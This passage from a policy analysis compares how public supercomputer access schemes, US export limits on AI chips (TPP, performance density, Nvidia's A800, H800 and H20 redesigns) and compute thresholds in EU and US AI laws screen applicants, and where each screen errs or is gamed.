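The smallest route gives time to anyone who passes the checks, in order of arrival rather than on merit (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* also offers time in order of arrival. It allows up to 50,000 GPU hours, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, and applicants must clearly demonstrate their requirements, according to Bayern Innovativ (2025), a Bavarian innovation agency.

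Experts assess requests for more than 50,000 GPU hours. *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the call on the funding website Granted, lists two deadlines a month and a maximum request of 4.6 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Spain. However, the machine's monthly cap of 339,000 GPU hours would limit a 12-month project to about 4.1 million.

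How long applicants wait depends on more than the size of their project. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives four months for the peer review of a conventional large scientific project and six months for an extreme-scale one. EuroHPC JU designed the company routes to be fast and require little paperwork. For a start-up, the harm from a four-month delay could easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly better choice of projects.

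EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives industry up to 30% of EuroHPC's access time. Companies' applications linked to certain European Innovation Council awards pass automatically, without evaluation, and get priority. This avoids a second review, but any mistakes the first reviewers made carry over.

### The four ACCESS tiers

ACCESS measures most awards in credits. One credit covers roughly an hour on a processor core or a gigabyte of storage, according to its *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU hour takes more than one credit. The limits in ACCESS's *Project Types* therefore can't be compared directly with the European ones.

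| Tier | Maximum allocation | Main documents | Review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | Summary and CV | Check of eligibility and suitability | Apply at any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One-page description and CV | Check of eligibility and suitability | Apply at any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | Three-page description and CV | Expert panel | Apply at any time |
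| Maximize | No fixed credit limit; awarded in each machine's own units | Ten-page proposal, performance data and CV | Expert panel | Two rounds a year, with projects starting two months after the deadline |

The panel considers whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, and whether they would use the machine efficiently. For Maximize requests, ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* also requires a document of up to five pages on how fast the applicant's program runs and how well it scales. Applicants must disclose what other computing they can use, which is a more direct test of need than company size. Omitting this information is grounds for rejection.

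Reviewers don't reassess the science if another funder has already reviewed it for a grant. Applicants without such a grant have to defend the science as well as the computing plan. Reviewers can also award less time than an applicant requested, so some of their mistakes will be in how much time they award.

Missing a Maximize deadline can delay a project by six months. The round that closed on 31 July 2026 had a start date of 1 October, and the next start date is 1 April 2027. ACCESS suggests that researchers begin with a smaller project while they wait.

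ACCESS keeps checking projects after admitting them. In the three smaller tiers, it issues half the credits at the start and the other half after a progress report of up to three pages. A bad Explore project can therefore waste at most 200,000 credits before a report is due. Each machine's operator must also approve any request to exchange credits for time on that machine. These later checks are possible because the operators keep control of the machines.

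### The US and UK AI research resources

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a US pilot programme, gives researchers access to computing and models from public and private providers. Its eligibility rules differ from those of ACCESS mainly for companies. According to Microsoft, which supports the pilot, start-ups and small businesses need a federal grant to qualify, so those with only private funding are excluded however good their projects are. ACCESS lets commercial researchers apply without a grant if they are willing to publish their work. The NAIRR pilot also encourages applications from rural areas, minority-serving institutions and places covered by a federal programme to stimulate competitive research.

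NAIRR also asks for more from larger projects. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) asks for a short description for Start-Up requests and makes awards within two weeks. According to the NAIRR Pilot instructions, the original research route requires a description of up to three pages, which staff from several participating sites review. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a US government supercomputing centre, said that requests submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a later article, says the decision comes at the end of the following month.

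In the United Kingdom, the AI Research Resource has several routes with different tests. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol:

- Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU hours to researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations.
- Rapid Access offers up to 20,000 to small and medium-sized organisations.
- AI Open Access offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million for work in priority areas such as medical research and nuclear fusion.

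*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the government research funder UKRI, requires Rapid Access applicants to be UK businesses with a number from Companies House, the company register. A self-employed researcher whom ACCESS would exclude could therefore qualify if she had a small registered company developing an AI product. A registration number shows that a company exists but is little evidence of its competence. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, which covers another machine in the scheme, adds that projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country.

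### When a review pays for itself

A rough calculation shows why these schemes review large requests more closely. According to an estimate by Granted, 50,000 GPU hours in the European scheme have a commercial value of about $150,000, or $3 an hour. Suppose that one request in five would waste all its hours, and that a $1,000 review catches half of those requests without refusing any good projects. The review then saves, on average, a tenth of the value of each request.

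For a request of 1,000 GPU hours, worth $3,000, the review saves $300, which is less than it costs. For 50,000 GPU hours it saves $15,000. The review breaks even at about 3,300 GPU hours, and this threshold would be higher if it also refused some good projects or made applicants wait.

The amount requested is a useful guide in allocating supercomputer time because a project can't waste more than it receives. A company offering a restricted cyber model can't rely on the same rule, since an attacker might do great harm while using the model only a little.

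A limit such as 50,000 GPU hours also gives applicants a reason to ask for slightly less than they want. Bunching below the poverty threshold in Colombia was a sign of false records, but bunching below a computing limit could be harmless or even useful, because a team that trims its request leaves more time for others. ACCESS encourages researchers to use resources efficiently enough to fit within a tier.

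### Splitting a project into small requests

Applicants may be able to avoid a full review by dividing a large project into several small requests. Unlike trimming a request, this saves no machine time.

ACCESS limits this by tying projects to grants. Researchers without funding can have only one project, apart from special cases such as teaching. Those with several grants can generally have one project per grant, and the total credits for any one grant can't exceed the Accelerate limit of 3 million. A researcher with two grants could therefore receive 3 million credits through two Discover projects, with a one-page description for each and no panel review. But the second project requires a second grant, which is hard to obtain just to get around a page limit.

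Under the UK's Innovator route, intended for larger projects, an individual could lead only one application, but UKRI set no limit on applications from an organisation. A university with many eligible researchers could therefore submit many proposals. This gives large institutions more chances than small ones, though it may be fair if the projects are distinct.

ACCESS also requires a researcher based abroad to have a US-based project leader. That leader must play a substantive part in the work, so an eligible person cannot lead in name only.

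### The advantage of earlier users

Reviewers have good reason to look for experience with a supercomputer, but it is hard to gain without access to one. The ACCESS panel considers earlier usage and publications where they exist. For its most competitive machines, ACCESS asks for performance data from test runs on the machine itself. If two equally good teams apply and only one gets time, that team will have a stronger application in the next round.

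Small allocations reduce this advantage by letting newcomers collect test results. For the Innovator route, UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial before releasing the full allocation. Such arrangements help new research groups, but not people whom the eligibility rules exclude from even the smallest tier.

ACCESS may also reduce a team's later Maximize award if the team left much of an earlier one unused. According to Startup Mag, a newcomer to the Innovator route could demonstrate feasible use by, for example, consuming at least 10,000 GPU hours during the trial. GPU hours are easy to count, but they show only that the machine was busy. Both rules give teams some reason to run jobs of little scientific value.

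Experienced applicants may also apply sooner, which helps when earlier proposals get time first. In an earlier EuroHPC call for AI projects, two experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria, according to Stylianou of EuroCC Cyprus. Proposals passed if they scored at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total, and EuroHPC JU then awarded time in order of arrival rather than ranking them. If hours ran short, a proposal scoring 10 could get time ahead of a later one scoring 15. EuroHPC JU's newer call for scientists also uses order of arrival after expert review.

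### Unknown error rates

Demand exceeds supply on at least some machines. Granted's copy of the Large Scale call reports that MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI had closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) counts 2,334 projects that have received 145 million node hours since December 2021. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. The update doesn't give the number of applications, so we can't calculate an approval rate from these figures.

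Neither EuroHPC JU's totals nor the ACCESS rules show how many refusals were mistakes, and an approval rate would not show this either. Ineligible people are even harder to count, because most of them presumably never apply.

A scheme could estimate how often it wrongly refuses applicants by giving time to a random sample of them and comparing their results with those of similar projects it had admitted. Giving 100 refused applicants 1,000 GPU hours each would use 100,000 GPU hours, the same as two maximum-size Fast Lane awards, worth about $300,000 by Granted's estimate. The main risk is that much of this time would be wasted. A company restricting access to a dangerous model could not safely run the same experiment, because some of the randomly admitted applicants might be attackers.

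## Performance limits on exported AI chips

A government that licenses chip exports usually decides only once, before delivery, whereas a supercomputer centre can stop a bad project partway. Since October 2022, the United States has based this decision mainly on the chip's destination and rated speed. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell under the limits. The government then changed the limits, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit them. The rules and most of the specifications are public, so anyone can compare each limit with the chip that followed it.

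### Why the rules rely on speed

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, raised concerns that China was using advanced chips to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its population. The target trait is therefore how much a chip would help its buyer do such work.

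BIS can't observe whether a buyer will put a chip to military use, since the same chip can simulate a warhead or recommend products on a shopping site. The Chinese government also works to remove barriers between civilian and military industry, so a buyer's civilian status is weak evidence of how it will use a chip. A chip's speed is much easier to establish, because the designer publishes it and a laboratory can check it. Speed is also plausibly related to military use, since modelling explosions and missile flights takes a lot of calculation.

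Under the 2022 rule, most applications to send China a chip above the limit faced a *presumption of denial*, meaning the government normally refused them. This applied even to a Chinese hospital that wanted chips to train a diagnostic model, and if the hospital were harmless, turning it down would be a false refusal. A chip just below the limit could go to almost any buyer that the United States had not blacklisted, including some that might help the military.

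Sellers may also refuse sales that the rules allow. One company or trade group told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that small firms unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and stop legitimate exports. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, BIS denied that only a handful of people could understand its controls, but it did simplify the calculation.

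### How to calculate a chip's score

*Total processing performance (TPP)* is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent a number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.

Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

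TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length therefore makes speeds in different number formats comparable. If the formats give different results, the limit applies to the highest one.

*Performance density* is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.0. If a designer cut the A100's design in half, each half would have the same density but a TPP of only 2,496. A buyer could use two halves in place of one A100, and a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would not cover either of them. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the density limit as a response to buyers replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

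Two other speeds affect which tasks a chip suits. *Interconnect bandwidth* is how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, and *memory bandwidth* is how quickly it reads from its own memory. The table shows which of the four measures each rule used and how the main chips scored. The specifications for the A800, H800 and H20 are widely reported figures. A dash means that the rule did not use the measure or that the figure is irrelevant to the case.

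| Limit or chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, October 2022 | 4,800 or more, and interconnect at its limit | – | 600 or more | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Upper limits, October 2023 | 4,800 or more | any | – | – |
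| | or 1,600 or more | with 5.92 or more | – | – |
| Lower limits, October 2023 | 2,400 to 4,800 | with 1.6 to 5.92 | – | – |
| | or 1,600 or more | with 3.2 to 5.92 | – | – |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | below 21,000 | – | – | below 6,500 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | – | – | 6,000 |

### Slower links in the A800 and H800

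The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both the arithmetic limit and the interconnect limit, which ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. The A100's links ran at that speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same with the newer H100, cutting its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling it as the H800.

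The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by reducing either speed. It kept the speed its customers valued more. Hardt and colleagues' model of gaming predicts this behaviour, since it assumes that applicants look for the least burdensome way to satisfy a published rule.

Limiting interconnect speed was reasonable, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. But the effect of slower links depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for data. Suppose a training job on H100s spends 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% waiting. On H800s the waiting takes 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 12.5% longer. Link speed, the proxy, has fallen by more than half, but the chip does only about a ninth less work on this job in the same time. Engineers can reduce the loss further by scheduling arithmetic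 while data is in transit, and a job that fits on one chip loses nothing.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that competed with leading American ones when it came out in December 2024. The H800 was clearly still useful for the kind of work the rule was meant to hinder.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect criterion in October 2023. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that criterion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density (BIS, 2023). Slowing a chip's interconnect no longer avoided the licence requirement, and the A800 and H800 both became restricted.

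### The H20 and the limits of October 2023

The new rule had two sets of limits. The upper set covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as less powerful chips with very high performance density. The lower set covered chips with moderate performance and performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, BIS wanted to restrict chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

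The rule also depended on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800 was exempt, while a data-centre chip with the same speed might not be. This exemption spared many harmless sales to gamers. However, a company can change how it markets a chip far more easily than it can change the chip's speed, which is presumably why the exemption did not cover the fastest gaming chips.

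Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the lower limit of 2,400. Its performance density of 2.9 is 9% below the limit of 3.2 that applies to chips in its range. Falling narrowly short of both limits is hard to explain by chance, although one chip can't form a statistical cluster like the one in Colombia's poverty scores.

The H20's score was accurate, unlike the false answers in Colombia. The chip is about as large as an H100 but has only 15% of its arithmetic speed. Matching one H100 would therefore take almost seven H20s, plus the extra electricity and networking to run them. For training, the limit worked as intended.

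When a chip runs a finished model, memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all 70 gigabytes about 48 times per second and an H20 about 57 times, because Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory. The H20 could therefore write faster for a single user, even though it was meant to be the inferior chip. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 is faster.

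The 2023 limits thus treated the H20 as a weak chip, although it was strong for some kinds of work. Whether Nvidia was gaming the rule depends on what the government wanted to prevent. If it only wanted to stop China from training new models, the H20 was mostly a genuine concession. If it also wanted to stop Chinese companies and the army from running models on a large scale, the H20 met the limits but kept most of the capability they were meant to restrict.

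In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government effectively brought back one criterion and added another, by letter to a company instead of by a general rule. It later allowed some sales under licence.

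Each adjustment took a year or more. Chinese customers could buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023, and the H20 without a licence until April 2025. When companies asked for more time to prepare for new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month wait in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

### The diffusion rule

Limiting each chip's speed does not limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble. Seven slow chips can often replace one fast one, and a company in a third country can buy fast chips and pass them on. In January 2025, BIS under President Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which based its limits on quantity and destination as well as speed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries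 and organisations willing to take security measures.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, remained almost entirely shut out. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could receive only a limited quantity of chips.

BIS measured that quantity in total TPP, the sum of the chips' individual scores. The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that met the security requirements could obtain larger allowances. This gave operators a reason to make real improvements to their security, which the government cared about.

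A recipient in the middle tier, such as a university that wanted 200 chips, could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence and without using up its country's allowance. This exemption, like the simpler tests for small supercomputer requests, was based on the assumption that a modest amount of computing power could do only modest harm. It also had the same weakness, since the annual limit worked only if the seller could tell when several recipients were really one.

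Because the allowances were measured in TPP, which doesn't account for memory bandwidth, two countries with the same allowance could have quite different capacity to run models, depending on the chips they chose. The tiers were also crude, because the same tier applied to a careful hospital and a careless reseller in the same country.

Exporters were to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but earlier that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Without enforcement, nobody can measure whether the caps would have reduced diversion or how many harmless customers they would have turned away.

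### The H200 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. JD Supra, a law-firm news service, describes this payment as a fee to the US government. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's explanation of the policy, gives the H200's TPP as 15,832 (989.5 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits). This is 3.3 times the 2022 limit.

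The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips above the 2023 limits still needed a licence, but if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS would review the application case by case instead of presuming refusal. Memory bandwidth, which the 2022 rule had left out, was now one of the main criteria.

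AMD was selling the MI325X before the rule existed, although its TPP, 1% below the new ceiling, makes it look like another chip designed to fit a limit. BIS names it as an example of the chips it meant to include, so the agency most likely chose a ceiling just above it. A score just below a threshold may therefore mean that the regulator set the threshold to fit an existing chip.

BIS also made it difficult to design a new chip to fit under this ceiling. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule was published, and the applicant has to explain any change to its specifications since launch. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the units of the same product shipped to customers in the United States, so a product made only for China would have no allowance.

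This cap depends on US sales. If Nvidia sells a million H200s in the United States, it can send China up to 500,000. The diffusion rule instead set a fixed amount of computing power for each country. The cap keeps China's supply of that chip below America's, but still lets China acquire a great deal of computing power. Applicants must also show that their exports won't delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity that American customers need. These conditions address scarcity and have little to do with whether a particular Chinese buyer is dangerous.

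An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale has to choose and test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The test measures the proxy accurately, but it doesn't measure what the buyer plans to do with the chips. To assess those plans, BIS relies on a separate review of the buyer's security, its checks on its own customers and the remote users it expects to serve.

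A chip's specifications therefore determine whether an application gets a detailed review, and officials then look at the buyer. BIS expected the change to result in roughly 100 more applications a year. Because a single application can cover thousands of chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, even an expensive review adds little to the cost of a chip.

### Lawful redesign and smuggling

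The A800, H800 and H20 were legal products with accurately reported specifications. Smugglers instead conceal the recipient or destination of a chip that is over the limit. The government can respond to lawful redesign by choosing a better measure of performance, but this does not stop smuggling, because smuggled chips already exceed the limit.

Smuggled chips are hard to count. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from December. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The number would be lower for newer chips that use more power. The total may also include restricted chips that arrived legally, so it is best treated as a rough upper estimate of the number smuggled.

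The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the United States does not let China buy. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using these chips. Such patterns can at most identify the type of chip, not whether it was in China, since a Chinese company might have rented it in another country.

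### Did the limits slow China's access?

The best evidence that they did is the difference between the chips Chinese companies can buy legally and those their competitors use. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the US government never granted Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China. The H20 was even slower for training. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the difference, but they probably cost more and are less reliable than chips bought the ordinary way. When the United States restricted renting in November 2026, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

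Critics reply that Nvidia could design chips to fit each published limit, and that the resulting chips were better for China than the government had intended. They also say the limits help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument while lobbying for H200 sales, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). The US government accepted part of this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

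China's response to the H200 complicates both arguments. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

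Beijing gave up a lot to protect its own chip industry if H200s would have done much to relieve a shortage. Otherwise, Washington's earlier limits were holding back less than their supporters thought. Several large Chinese internet companies did buy about 10,000 H200s each, which suggests that they wanted the chips more than their government did. Because both governments were restricting the trade, low American sales to China in late 2026 are poor evidence of what the US limits achieved.

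Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the limits, so their effect on it can't be fairly tested. The chips' specifications support the narrower conclusion that the 2023 limits hurt Chinese buyers much more than the 2022 limit did. Nvidia could meet the 2022 limit by slowing the links between chips, but it had to give up most of the arithmetic speed to meet the 2023 limits.

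The cost to American suppliers is also disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions of November 2026 could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. During such a shortage, chips from a refused sale mostly go to another buyer, but a refusal would cost Nvidia more if demand fell.

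### The rules in force in late 2026

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which BIS said it had never enforced. It kept the practice of judging chips by TPP and performance density, and the case-by-case policy for the H200 remained available. A chip bound for China therefore falls into one of three groups:

- A chip below the October 2023 limits needs no licence on account of its speed, unless the government has told the seller otherwise, as it did with the H20.
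- A chip above those limits gets a case-by-case review if it is below the January 2026 ceiling and the seller meets the conditions.
- Any faster chip faces a presumption of denial.

A chip's destination now matters more. The United States already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists new requirements for the United Arab Emirates. Separate tests of a buyer's ownership apply worldwide.

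Quantity limits also returned, this time for remote access. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other embargoed countries, remote access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low and notes that the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large. That exemption applied to what a company could import, whereas the new threshold applies to what a data centre can rent out.

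The November rule also tightened checks on factories that make chips designed by other companies. A factory may not know how fast a finished chip will be, so in 2023 BIS told manufacturers to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. Certain advanced chips now count as restricted by default if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer, and the November rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to show that such a chip is below the limits. This catches designers who understate a chip's performance, but it also delays honest designers who are not yet approved or authorised. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold to be one of the main points of contention.

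## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Laws on finished AI models mostly set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training, whereas export rules for chips are based on chip speed. Lawmakers want to identify models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Compute thresholds determine which developers must notify a regulator, test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Crossing a threshold rarely bars a model from the market, but these duties can lead to limits on its release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

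A dangerous model below the threshold does not receive this scrutiny, which is a false admission. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold must meet duties that protect nobody, which is similar to a false refusal.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and then adjusting its parameters to predict better. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives a simple estimate:

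Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25. A model of the same size would cross the threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

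Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine the formula in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre. For the Llama model, a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is close enough for most purposes.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. If they achieved 40% of that, within the usual range of 20% to 60%, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days. This method requires no details of the model's design or training data, so an outsider can check the result more easily.

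Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This matters little for a model far from a threshold, but near the 10^25 threshold one method might give 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, putting the model below the threshold by one method and above it by the other. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and would use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example, the mean is about 0.95 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

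Experts also disagree about which operations to count. The AI Act's introductory text includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the initial large training run, because developers fine-tune a model many times and would have to keep recalculating the total. Erben and colleagues would count computing that directly updates the final model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments or the generation of artificial data that other models could reuse. Each of these definitions leaves out some computing that makes a model more capable. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) include an annex on training compute.

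### The two European thresholds

The EU's lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify *general-purpose* models, whose developers all have some duties, such as those on copyright. A model normally qualifies if it exceeds this figure and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A language model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above the figure may be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may still be general enough.

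The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses *systemic risk*. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and secure it against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers are expected under the Act to know beforehand, because they have to reserve so much computing capacity for training.

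A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on other criteria. According to the Commission's page on its guidelines, it accepts both notifications and requests to reassess designations. A model misclassified by the threshold can therefore be reclassified if someone notices the mistake.

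According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which as a guideline means using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% of the model's pre-training compute. The guideline exempts almost every business that adapts a model for its own use, but it also exempts small changes that greatly improve one dangerous skill.

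EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a specialised model that generates protein designs. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that such a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, but that the EU apparently cannot classify it as a systemic risk under the current rules. The obstacle is the legal definition of a general-purpose model and the Commission's narrow reading of it. A lower compute threshold would not remove this obstacle, because the law applies its systemic-risk test only to general-purpose models.

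### Compute and revenue in American laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model ESM3 exceeded the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

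California's bill SB 1047 then combined compute with cost, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million on optimistic assumptions. At that price, the bill would have covered only models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They also cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years, so a fixed cost threshold rises when measured in operations. After one doubling, the bill's threshold would have been about 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

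California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and uses revenue instead of cost. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. If they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, they must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely and use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois legislation on advanced models uses similar measures.

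Revenue is a second easily measured proxy, mostly for whether a company can afford to comply. Accountants already calculate it, and few companies would give up many sales to avoid publishing a safety plan. But it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no customers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, yet it would have only the lighter duties under California's law.

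Revenue is also an unreliable guide to how many people use a model, because a developer that gives its model away may reach millions of users and earn almost nothing. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring use directly, because some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of people affected. However, nobody can count a model's users before its release.

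### The case for counting operations

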